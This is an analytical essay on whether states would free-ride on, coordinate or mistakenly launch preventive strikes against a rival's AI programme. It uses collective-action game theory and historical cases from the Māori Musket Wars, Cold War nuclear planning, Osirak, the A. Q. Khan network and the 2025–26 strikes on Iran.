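Several states may fear the same AI programme, and all would gain if any one of them stopped it. Each can hope that another will attack. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a result while leaving the burden of achieving it to others.

### A strike as a public good

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) describe two properties, either of which makes something a public good: nobody can stop those who did not contribute from benefiting, and supplying it to one more member of the group costs little or nothing. A strike that delayed a feared AI programme by five years would have both. Every state that feared the programme would benefit from the delay, whether or not it had helped.

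The striker would bear most of the burden. It would pay for the operation, lose the aircraft, take the blame for any civilian deaths and be the obvious target for retaliation. Bystanders can also be attacked, as the Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the UAE and Bahrain showed.

Governments face a similar problem with terrorism. Arce and Sandler's *Counterterrorism* (2005) finds that they usually do too little to attack terrorist groups, because attacking them protects every potential target, and too much to defend themselves, because they keep most of the benefit. A government that feared a rival's AI could likewise spend its money securing its own networks and leave others to bomb data centres.

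### Why the largest beneficiary pays most

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a public good for their members, and are less likely to obtain any. He and Zeckhauser applied the idea to alliances. In one of their examples, Big Atlantis values defence more than its ally, Little Atlantis. Suppose that Big Atlantis would buy ten units on its own and Little Atlantis four. Once Big Atlantis has bought ten, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought, so it buys nothing and Big Atlantis pays for all ten.

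When Olson and Zeckhauser allow for the strain that heavy spending puts on the larger country, their result is less extreme, but the larger country still pays more than its share. Their figures for NATO in 1964 fit this fairly well. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal, one of the smallest members, spent 7.7 per cent, but it was fighting colonial wars in Africa. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, a later critique, sets out evidence against the theory and questions what it means to call America's allies free-riders.

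Olson and Zeckhauser also describe an exception. In an all-out war, a country may want so much defence that it does not cut back when its allies do more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States mobilised. Governments that expected a rival's AGI to threaten their survival might do the same. Feng's (2025) undergraduate thesis models a conflict over Taiwan's chip industry and finds that a third state has less reason to free-ride on its ally's fighting when the outcome will also affect the future balance of power.

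### The volunteer's dilemma

Unlike a defence budget, which can be larger or smaller, a strike either happens or does not, and one capable state may be enough to carry it out. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann studied this kind of problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), using a game in which every player benefits if at least one of them acts, but each player who acts bears a cost.

Suppose that m states would each gain b from a strike, and that any state that strikes loses c, which is less than b. A state would strike if it were sure nobody else would, because b − c is better than nothing, but it would wait and get the whole of b if it were sure someone else would strike. The states could therefore settle on one striker, and none would want to change its decision. But any of the m states could be the striker, and Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually cannot settle on one without coordinating.

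If the states cannot coordinate and nothing distinguishes them, each may end up acting unpredictably. Let q be the probability that any one of them waits. A state that waits gets b unless all the others wait too, so waiting is worth

b × (1 − q^(m−1)).

Striking is worth b − c, whatever the others do. If striking were worth more, every state would strike, and each would then wish it had left the job to the others. If waiting were worth more, nobody would strike, and each would wish it had. The states can therefore be content to act unpredictably only if the two are worth the same:

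b − c = b × (1 − q^(m−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(m−1)).

Nobody strikes if all m states wait, which happens with probability q^m, or

(c/b)^(m/(m−1)).

On average, each state gets only b − c, the same payoff as if it were certain to strike alone. The risk that no state will strike exactly offsets the chance that another state will do it instead.

With a benefit b of 80 and a cost c of 20, a lone state would certainly strike. With two potential strikers, the chance that neither strikes is 6 per cent, and with five, the chance that nobody does is 18 per cent. Adding more states never raises this chance above c/b, or 25 per cent. Once there are several states, the benefit relative to the cost therefore matters more than the number of states.

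### How more rivals make waiting more tempting

The spread of AI reduces this benefit, because another rival may succeed even if the target fails. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the leading state has four allies that share the advantages of its AI, so that each of the five would gain 100 if every rival failed. As before, a strike raises the target's probability of failing by 0.8, and each other rival fails with probability 0.8. With n rivals, including the target, a strike is worth b = 100 × 0.8^n to each of the five and still costs the striker c = 20.

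| Rivals (n) | Benefit to each of the five (b) | Chance that a given state strikes | Chance that nobody strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 51 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 17 | 0 | 1 |

A state that waits saves 20 but risks losing the benefit b if the others wait too. That is a lot to risk when b is 80, but when b is 21 the state would gain only 1 by striking, so it has almost nothing to lose by waiting. With eight rivals, the benefit is less than the cost, so no state has any reason to strike.

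A lone state would strike if it had seven or fewer rivals. When any of five states could strike, each can wait for another to do it, and this free-riding makes a strike unlikely even with well under seven rivals. With five rivals, a strike would give the group a total benefit of 164 at a cost of 20, yet it is more likely than not that nobody strikes. Spread therefore discourages a strike sooner when there are several potential attackers than when there is only one.

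If bystanders also suffer retaliation, they have less to gain by waiting. Suppose every state that stays out loses 5 if another strikes, while strikers still lose 20. With one rival, the chance that nobody strikes falls from 18 to 13 per cent.

The states also choose at the same time in this example, and only once. Real governments could wait a few months and strike if nobody else had. That would make an eventual strike more likely, but the target might succeed in the meantime.

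### Sharing the cost

The chance of a strike also rises if the willing states share its cost. In Bergstrom's *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (2012), several players may volunteer but only one has to act. If the five states follow this rule and choose the striker by lot, the chance that nobody volunteers is 6 per cent with one rival and 33 per cent with five, compared with 18 and 54 per cent when every volunteer has to strike. The result is the same if the volunteers strike together and divide the cost of 20 equally. But Bergstrom finds that larger groups are still more likely to fail to act.

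Joint action might also reduce the total loss. Several navies can hunt pirates more cheaply than one, for example, because each has a smaller area to patrol. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that each volunteer's loss falls exponentially with the number of volunteers, and finds that a larger group may then be more likely to act if the initial loss is low enough. Under that assumption, with one rival, two strikers would each lose 5 instead of 20, and the chance that none of the five states struck would be less than 1 per cent. Retaliation probably does not fall that fast, because a target with enough missiles could hit each of two attackers as hard as it would hit one.

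### Paying the striker

States that do not want to fight can pay another to do it. The best-documented recent example is the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, in which the United States supplied most of the forces and its allies paid most of the extra cost. Allies had pledged about $54 billion in cash and in kind by 15 November 1991 and had paid about $50.5 billion of it, according to *Persian Gulf* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the American government for Congress. Payments reached $53.7 billion by the following April (GAO 1992).

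The countries with the most to lose pledged the largest sums. The Los Angeles Times' *PAYING THE COSTS* lists pledges of $16.8 billion from Saudi Arabia, $16.0 billion from Kuwait, $10.7 billion from Japan and $6.6 billion from Germany. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait together promised 61 per cent of the total, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would suggest.

It is less clear how much of the American cost this covered. GAO's *Cost of Operation Desert Shield and Desert Storm and Allied Contributions* (1991) gives the government's estimate as $60 billion, which would put the allies' share at about 90 per cent. GAO thought much less new money was needed that year, mainly because the estimate included costs Congress had already funded. In September, GAO (1991) still expected the cash pledges to cover the whole funding requirement, with almost $800 million to spare. By May 1992, GAO had concluded in *Operation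 Desert Shield/Storm* (1992) that the contributions would not quite cover the costs. Even so, the allies paid far more than the 50 per cent American officials had first planned for, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

In the example, wealthy states outside the group of five could promise 10 to any state that struck, cutting its cost of striking from 20 to 10. With five rivals, the chance that nobody struck would then fall from 54 to 23 per cent, and a strike could be worthwhile with up to ten rivals instead of seven. If the five instead paid one of their own members to strike and shared the cost equally, each could gain with up to 14 rivals.

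States asked to help pay for a strike can also free-ride, since each would prefer the others to pay. The striker also has to trust them to keep their promises. Soon after the fighting in the Gulf War ended in 1991, the allies had delivered only 28 per cent of what they had promised the United States. They paid nearly all the rest within months, but the United States was a close ally whose protection they still needed. A state that attacked an AI programme for a looser group of partners could be less confident of being paid.

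The 1991 Gulf War also had wide support because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Governments would find it harder to pay openly for a preventive strike, since they would share the blame and perhaps the retaliation. If a strike might bring nuclear retaliation, no plausible payment would compensate a government for that risk.

### When one state would act anyway

Free-riding does not prevent a strike if one state gains enough to act alone and knows that nobody else will. Suppose there are eight rivals and one of the five states has twice as much at stake as each of the others. A strike costs 20 and is worth 34 to that state but only 17 to each of the rest. The others will therefore never strike, and the state with the most at stake knows this, so it strikes. The others benefit without sharing the cost. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

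A strike to preserve an AI monopoly would probably benefit mainly the state that holds it. That state would lose most if the monopoly ended, and it might not want to share the benefits. Its allies might even fear its monopoly. The strike is then hardly a public good, and the leading state has to decide for itself whether it is worth carrying out. If several states instead fear that one leader will get AGI and dominate them all, each has much more reason to wait for another to strike. Free-riding should therefore do less to prevent strikes meant to preserve a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider more likely than strikes meant to prevent one.

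A striker may also get something the others do not, such as a longer lead or control of the territory where the chips are made. In the example, a private gain of 10 has the same effect as a payment of 10. If the private gain is more than 20, a state does best to strike regardless of what the others do, and several states might compete to be first.

A state may strike even when another could do so at lower cost. In *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009) model two countries threatened by the same terrorist group. Each country first decides how much effort to put into weakening the group, then how much to spend on protecting itself. They find that the country with higher defence costs and more interests abroad is likely to attack, sometimes even if the other could do so for less. The other country relies on its cheaper defences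 and free-rides. In a conflict over AI, a state with poorly protected networks might therefore be quicker to strike than a stronger state that could defend itself.

The order in which states decide can also matter. In *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, Konrad (2024) studies players who may be raided and can neutralise some of the raiders beforehand. Raids are fewest when the least attractive targets decide first and the most attractive decide last. A likely reason is that the most attractive target, when it decides last, can no longer rely on others to strike. If it decided first, it might hold back in the hope that others would act.

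Some leaders might want to be the ones who act. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put people in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one member $10. The others could volunteer to give up a small sum to help that person, and only the first volunteer paid. Between 15 and 36 per cent volunteered at the first possible moment, which Bergstrom and colleagues interpret as a preference for doing the good deed themselves. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the group would learn who had paid, and lowest when it cost $4 and nobody would know.

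If even 15 per cent of governments felt this way about a strike, the chance that at least one of five did would be 56 per cent. But giving a stranger a few dollars is very different from starting a war, so the experiment shows only that not everyone free-rides.

### Too many potential strikers

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone agrees that somebody should act, but states may disagree about whether a strike would do any good, and the most optimistic state can strike without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that in such cases harmful actions become more likely as the number of potential actors grows, even if they all want what is best for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

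In their model, an action has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each of N actors makes an independent estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each actor refrains with probability F(−V*). At least one therefore acts with probability

1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose a strike would do harm, with V* = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single state would strike by mistake 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one state strikes is 29 per cent with two states, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. The chance rises because more estimates make it more likely that one is far too high, not because any state has become more reckless.

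Governments could easily misjudge the value of attacking an AI programme, since they may not know how close it is to success or how quickly its owner could recover. Leaks can also mislead them, because a government unaware of some of the copies will overestimate what a strike can achieve. But if governments rely on the same intelligence, their errors are not independent. If all five had the same estimate, the chance of a mistaken strike would be 16 per cent, the same as for one state, although all five might then support it.

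States can reduce the danger by consulting one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1960s when each sounded out the other about China's nuclear programme. With five states, a majority vote would lower the chance of a mistaken strike from 58 to 3 per cent if everyone accepted the result. But governments may be unwilling to share secret intelligence, and a state convinced it is in danger might ignore the vote.

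A state can also correct for the problem by itself. If it is about to strike and others with similar information are not, it has reason to suspect that its estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of four potential actors should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. When the true value is −1, this lowers the chance of a mistaken strike from about 50 to 9 per cent. When the true value is +1, there is still a 94 per cent chance that someone acts.

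Requiring everyone to agree causes the opposite problem, because a single state that is too pessimistic can block a useful action. If the true value of a strike were +1 and all five states had to approve it, at least one would refuse 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as a real example, though they accept that many vetoes simply reflect national interests.

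A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that history does not support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissenters and whistleblowers have often done good, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A person who publishes a secret report is also a poor comparison for a state considering war. The mathematical argument depends only on whether states judge separately and make independent errors, not on how earlier dissenters fared.

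Their model optimistically assumes that states act for the common good. A real government might correctly judge that a strike would benefit itself and ignore the harm to everyone else. Having more actors able to strike would make such an attack more likely, even if nobody made a mistake.

### Which problem is more likely?

Free-riding can prevent many mistaken strikes as well as some good ones. Suppose that any of five states that wrongly thinks a strike would help assumes the others agree, and therefore waits 71 per cent of the time, as in the volunteer's dilemma with one rival. The chance of a mistaken strike then falls from 58 to 21 per cent. This protection may not last, because a state that realises the others do not intend to act may strike at once, even though their reluctance should make it doubt its own judgement.

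Free-riding is more likely when governments agree about the danger, have similar amounts at stake and would suffer heavy losses if they attacked. A war against a major nuclear power fits this description, unless one state has much more at stake than the rest. Mistaken strikes are more likely when governments disagree, keep their intelligence to themselves and can attack without losing much. A deniable cyberattack on an AI laboratory is an example. Any government that thought such an attack was justified would probably go ahead, because it would avoid little by waiting for others to act.

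The spread of AI could make preventive war less likely and sabotage more likely. It makes states more inclined to leave an expensive war to others, but leaked models that are good at finding software flaws make sabotage cheaper and allow more states to attempt it. That increases the chance that at least one will attack an AI programme that would have been better left alone, and the target may respond with more than a cyberattack.

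## What happened when states tried to stop one holder of spreading weapons knowledge?

No state has clearly gone to war to stop an AI programme, so the best historical evidence comes from muskets and nuclear weapons. As both spread from a few holders to many, groups that feared losing an advantage attacked, or considered attacking, others that were about to catch up.

### The Musket Wars

Early in the nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships began regularly visiting the north coast of New Zealand. The Māori tribes there were the first to own muskets and used them to raid tribes farther south that had none. Bas and Coe report that the fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Earlier clashes between tribes had usually been short, local and much less deadly.

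Bas and Coe argue that these were preventive wars. The northern tribes knew that traders would look for new markets, so their neighbours would soon have muskets too. Until then, the northern tribes could attack more easily, because muskets let them keep their distance from the enemy and potatoes, another European import, fed raiding parties on long journeys.

The raids did not stop the spread of muskets. A tribe could destroy a neighbour, but it could not control the traders or predict where their next ship would land. Some tribes later used small cannons, and some hired or seized European ships to raid other islands. The armed tribes still had good reason to attack, because they could keep the land and captives they gained even after their enemies' allies and neighbours had muskets.

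A state that bombed a rival's data centres would gain no land, so the benefit of attacking would depend much more on keeping the capability from spreading. The case is also weaker evidence of a preventive motive than it first appears, because muskets and potatoes made raiding more profitable and might have led to more of it even if the northern tribes had expected to keep their advantage.

### Why the United States let its nuclear monopoly end

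The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it considered fighting to stay that way but did not. In June 1946, President Harry Truman wrote a note to himself that began, "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". Senior officials also discussed a preventive attack. Most American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet test by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

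Historians and political scientists have offered three main explanations for American restraint. The first is that a war would have been too difficult and dangerous. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, the Soviet army could retaliate in Europe, and there were too few atomic bombs to cover all the Soviet targets. American planners also did not know enough about the Soviet atomic programme to limit an attack to it. But the United States rearmed in about two years after the Korean War began in 1950, and it could have started rearming in 1946.

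George Quester and Scott Silverstone emphasise moral restraint instead. An unprovoked attack would probably have killed millions of civilians, and American leaders doubted that the public would support it. Bas and Coe argue that the United States was waiting until a Soviet bomb was closer to completion.

Waiting helps to explain why the United States rearmed only after the Soviet test, but not why it still didn't attack once it was much better prepared. Some American officials continued to call for a preventive attack in the 1950s, but no president ordered one, and by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Most plausibly, the expected losses did most to prevent a war, and the mistaken forecast removed any urgency about reducing them. Bas and Coe conclude more cautiously, saying only that the usual evidence for the explanation based on expected losses fits their own explanation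 equally well.

Defeating the Soviet Union would not have preserved the American nuclear monopoly for long, because Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann calls an American attack on British nuclear facilities unthinkable. American officials worried about a Soviet bomb in particular, and an allied bomb did not change that.

The forecast went wrong partly because American officials did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the American programme. Some analysts also wrongly believed that the United States controlled the supply of material for bombs. A government that relied on its control of advanced AI chips could make a similar mistake, and might take longer to discover it, because copying model weights, unlike a nuclear explosion, can leave no sign that other countries would detect.

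### Did anyone free-ride on an attack against China?

China's nuclear programme looks like a good test of free-riding, because the United States and the Soviet Union both feared it and either could have attacked. Fuhrmann reports that President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force, including tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by Taiwanese agents. In July 1963, Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Moscow, but Khrushchev showed no interest in acting against it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

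In August 1969, six years after Harriman's visit, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had already fought on their border. President Richard Nixon's administration did not encourage an attack, and the Soviet Union did not launch one.

Neither refusal was free-riding, which would require both superpowers to want China disarmed and each to hope the other would do it. In 1963, Khrushchev would have had to help his main enemy against a communist state that was still formally his ally. By 1969, Nixon saw China as a possible counterweight to the Soviet Union, and he visited Beijing less than three years later. The United States expected a Soviet victory over China to harm its interests, so it had no reason to want the attack. The military burden mattered too, since American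 officials had rejected bombing China in the early 1960s partly because they thought that burden would be too great.

Fuhrmann describes several other occasions when one state asked another to help with an attack or carry it out.

| Year | State that asked | State it asked | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Soviet Union | United States | South Africa | The United States did not agree, and neither attacked |
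| 1977 | Israel | Iran | Iraq | Iran was not interested, but attacked in 1980 after Iraq invaded it |
| 1981 | Libya | Iraq and the Soviet Union | Israel | Both showed little interest, and Libya did not attack |
| 2007 | Israel | United States | Syria | The United States declined, and Israel attacked alone |

The Syrian case comes closest to free-riding. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar. Bush later wrote that his air force could easily have destroyed it, but an attack without warning would have created "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor itself, so the United States got the same result without the blame. Few leaders condemned the raid. Bush did not say that he was counting on Israel, but Israel had more at stake and was willing to act alone, as the theory of free-riding predicts.

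Iran attacked Iraq's nuclear programme only after it came to see Iraq as a greater danger. The Iranian government saw no reason to attack an Iraqi reactor in 1977, but its aircraft bombed the same programme three years later, days after Iraq had invaded. Iran had not been relying on Israel to attack in the meantime.

States that fear the same AI programme may likewise disagree about how dangerous it is, or about who would gain if it were destroyed. Such disagreement could keep them from attacking even if none of them is free-riding.

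### Did destroying Osirak delay an Iraqi bomb?

Iran's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor did little damage, but Israel destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981. Israel's attack has done more than any other to shape the debate about whether striking one programme works.

Iraq did not have a nuclear weapon ten years after Israel's raid, when it went to war with the United States and its allies over Kuwait. Supporters of the raid see this as proof that it succeeded. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked Israel for making the job easier. In an article arguing for an attack on Iran, Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote that Iraq and Syria had never fully resumed their nuclear programmes after Israel's raids.

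The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls Yadlin's claim misleading at best. It cites Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Dan Reiter and Richard Betts, who found that the raid persuaded Iraq's leaders that they needed their own nuclear deterrent. According to an analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq then pursued a bomb with far more focus and determination than before, and was on the verge of building one by 1991.

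Iraq also changed its methods. The Osirak reactor could have produced plutonium, but the later programme worked on enriching uranium. Saddam Hussein dispersed this work across secret sites, which he reinforced and protected with air defences. Israel was unaware of it for most of the 1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank. In 1991, 43 days of bombing failed to destroy the programme, which ended only when United Nations inspectors dismantled the equipment.

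Whether the raid bought time depends on how soon Iraq would have had a bomb without it. Osirak was a French-built reactor under international inspection, so Iraq would have found it hard to make plutonium there secretly. If Iraq had been many years from a bomb, the raid may have prevented very little while giving Saddam a reason to spend much more. But *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) points out that France, until then a critical supplier, refused to aid the programme after the raid. Iraq had to start again on a different and difficult route.

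The raid may therefore have delayed Iraq by some years, but there is much stronger evidence that it made Iraq more determined and more secretive. A state that lost its AI data centres might react the same way, though published models could help it recover faster.

### Suppliers that survive the strike

France's refusal to keep supplying Iraq after Israel's 1981 raid is an exception to the argument that other holders will help the target recover. The raid made nuclear cooperation with Iraq politically embarrassing, and France was a large state with a reputation to protect. A secret supplier may care much less about embarrassment. Israel's 2007 raid destroyed the Syrian reactor but did nothing to North Korea, which had been helping to build it.

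The best-known secret supplier was the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. While working for a company in the Netherlands in the 1970s, he copied designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and took them to Pakistan. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using middlemen and workshops in several countries. Libya also received plans for a nuclear warhead. An intermediary offered Khan's help to Iraq in 1990, nine years after the attack on Osirak, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap.

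Intelligence work and diplomacy ended Khan's network. Bombing any one customer would have left it free to supply the others. In October 2003, the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which soon gave up its weapons programme. Pakistan put Khan under house arrest in 2004. Investigators later found digital copies of weapon designs on computers belonging to the network's Swiss members. They could destroy those copies but could not be sure they had found them all.

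An attack on Khan's own laboratory might have done more than an attack on a customer. Fuhrmann reports that in the 1980s India planned, with Israeli help, to bomb the laboratory's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike but called it off at the last minute. India wanted to stop a Pakistani bomb, not to protect other countries from Khan's customers. The strike would have come before most of the network's sales, but Khan would still have had his designs and European contacts unless the attack had killed him or scattered his staff.

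A. Q. Khan's customers still had to make or buy thousands of centrifuges and learn to run them, and Libya made little progress. Published AI weights are much easier to use.

A strike on one programme might instead frighten others into giving up. The strategist Matthew Kroenig argued this after the United States bombed Iran in 2025. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* describes his argument and rejects it. If Kroenig is right, the benefit could be large. In the earlier example with eight rivals, the attacker lost 3 by striking one of them. If the strike also halved every other rival's chance of success, from 20 to 10 per cent, the attacker would gain about 21.

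The record offers little support for the idea that attacking one state strongly deters others. The attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor did not stop Syria from secretly building a reactor, and neither that attack nor the later one on Syria's reactor stopped Iran from enriching uranium. The deterrent effect may be larger than the known cases suggest, because leaders who gave up early for fear of attack would be hard to identify. But deterrence could not remove a capability that other holders already had.

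### When do states attack nuclear programmes, and does it work?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. None of the target states had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that an attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two governments had conflicting foreign-policy interests.

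Their coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which means that such conflict made an attack more likely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, but they did not test whether a different analysis would give the same answer.

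These results suggest that attackers usually fear one particular government. When Israel bombed Osirak, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had nuclear weapons, and India had tested a device, but this didn't make Israel less afraid of an Iraqi bomb. Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear facilities, although some suspected that Algeria wanted a bomb too. According to Fuhrmann, this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

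A working paper by Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attackers. But Indian officials said they had feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta, and Bush gave a similar reason for refusing Olmert. One explanation is that these concerns deter leaders who feel only moderately threatened, but not those who believe their country's survival is at stake.

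Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. They count only two in peacetime, the raids on Iraq and Syria, which modestly delayed the targets' programmes. The wartime attacks were less effective because aircraft missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. The two peacetime raids are thin evidence about what an average strike would achieve, because the attacker chose the targets and each programme was built around a single reactor.

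Attacks seem to work best against a programme that depends on one facility. Germany's wartime nuclear programme needed heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. An Allied bombing raid in November 1943 set back production by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany. In 1991, by contrast, the United States did not know that some of Iraq's nuclear facilities existed.

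Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify legally. Early attacks are also worth less in the illustrative numbers. With a yearly loss of 5 and future losses discounted at 5 per cent, a five-year delay is worth 22 if the rival would otherwise succeed now. If the rival would have needed another ten years, it is worth only 13, and the delay would have to last eight years to offset the loss of 20 from the strike itself.

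The main gap in this evidence is that the attacked states had no nuclear weapons. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered attacking China in 1969, but neither government did. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear facility in 1991, but they missed by a wide margin. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, so the success rate of past raids is very weak evidence of how an attack on either would go.

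### Iran since June 2025

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps considered an attack on Iran less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries then exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024. On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, and the United States joined in attacking Iran's nuclear sites. This sequence fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states are more likely to attack the nuclear programmes of countries they have already fought. They had also warned that Iran's nuclear programme would be harder to destroy than Iraq's or Syria's because Iran had spread it over many sites, might be hiding others, and had enough experts to rebuild.

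The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants. *Reuters* (2026), an account of a Reuters report by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, gives American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb and build the weapon. The estimate was three to six months before the attack and nine to twelve months afterwards.

A second, much longer war began on 28 February 2026 and included more attacks on nuclear sites. Yet in early May the American estimate was still nine months to a year, according to Israel National News' *US report*, which also relies on Reuters. Israel had hit several nuclear facilities, but the United States had concentrated on Iran's conventional forces and arms industry, and Iran still had its highly enriched uranium.

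The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, cannot say where that uranium is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors have been unable to verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. The highly enriched uranium is 60 per cent pure, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs. Analysts believe that about half is in tunnels at Isfahan, too deep for American bombs to reach.

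Because of the strikes, inspectors also lost most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear facilities. Before June 2025, they visited the facilities almost daily. By November 2026, the only one they had visited recently was the power station at Bushehr. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) describes an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or what condition it is in.

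Officials and analysts disagree about how much the attacks achieved. President Donald Trump has said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's programme. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and other officials argue that the later destruction of Iran's air defences reduced the danger further, because Iran will find it harder to protect its sites. Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. But Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, says that, as far as anyone knows, Iran still has all its nuclear material.

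The US-Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites wrecked buildings and centrifuges. In October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that there was no evidence Iran had repaired the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The uranium and much of the expertise appear to have survived. How close Iran is to a bomb depends on whether it can use that uranium and expertise at other sites, and nobody outside the country seems to know whether it can.

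If the intelligence estimate is right, the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. In the illustrative numbers, that delay spares the attacker a loss of about 2.5, an eighth of what it loses by striking. For the delay alone to justify the attack, the attacker would have to lose about 40, instead of 5, for each year that Iran had nuclear weapons.

But the estimate measures how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, not when it will have one. Fear of another attack may keep Iran from making that decision, in which case the real delay could be much longer. The apparent lack of repairs after more than a year supports this view, though Iran could be working in places inspectors have never seen. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

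The attacks have not made Iran more willing to accept limits. In July 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that his country would not accept being bombed and then asked for details of its sites, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*.

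Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the country built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats (state media, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Other governments could decide to build their data centres underground for the same reason. Data centres are harder to bury than nuclear sites because they need a lot of electricity and cooling, but a state could easily hide copies of its model weights underground before an attack.

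### Uranium, weights and chips

Unlike a hidden copy of an AI model, Iran's missing uranium cannot be duplicated, though either could survive the destruction of the laboratory that produced it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* calls uranium or plutonium fit for a bomb "the most essential ingredient", and producing it takes large, specialised plants.

| | Enriched uranium | Computing power | Model weights |
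|---|---|---|---|
| Can a state share it and still keep all of it? | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of destroying half | Halves the number of possible bombs | Roughly halves the work that the AI can do at once | None, if a working copy survives |
| How a state replaces it | By enriching more, over months or years | By buying, making or renting chips | By copying a file |

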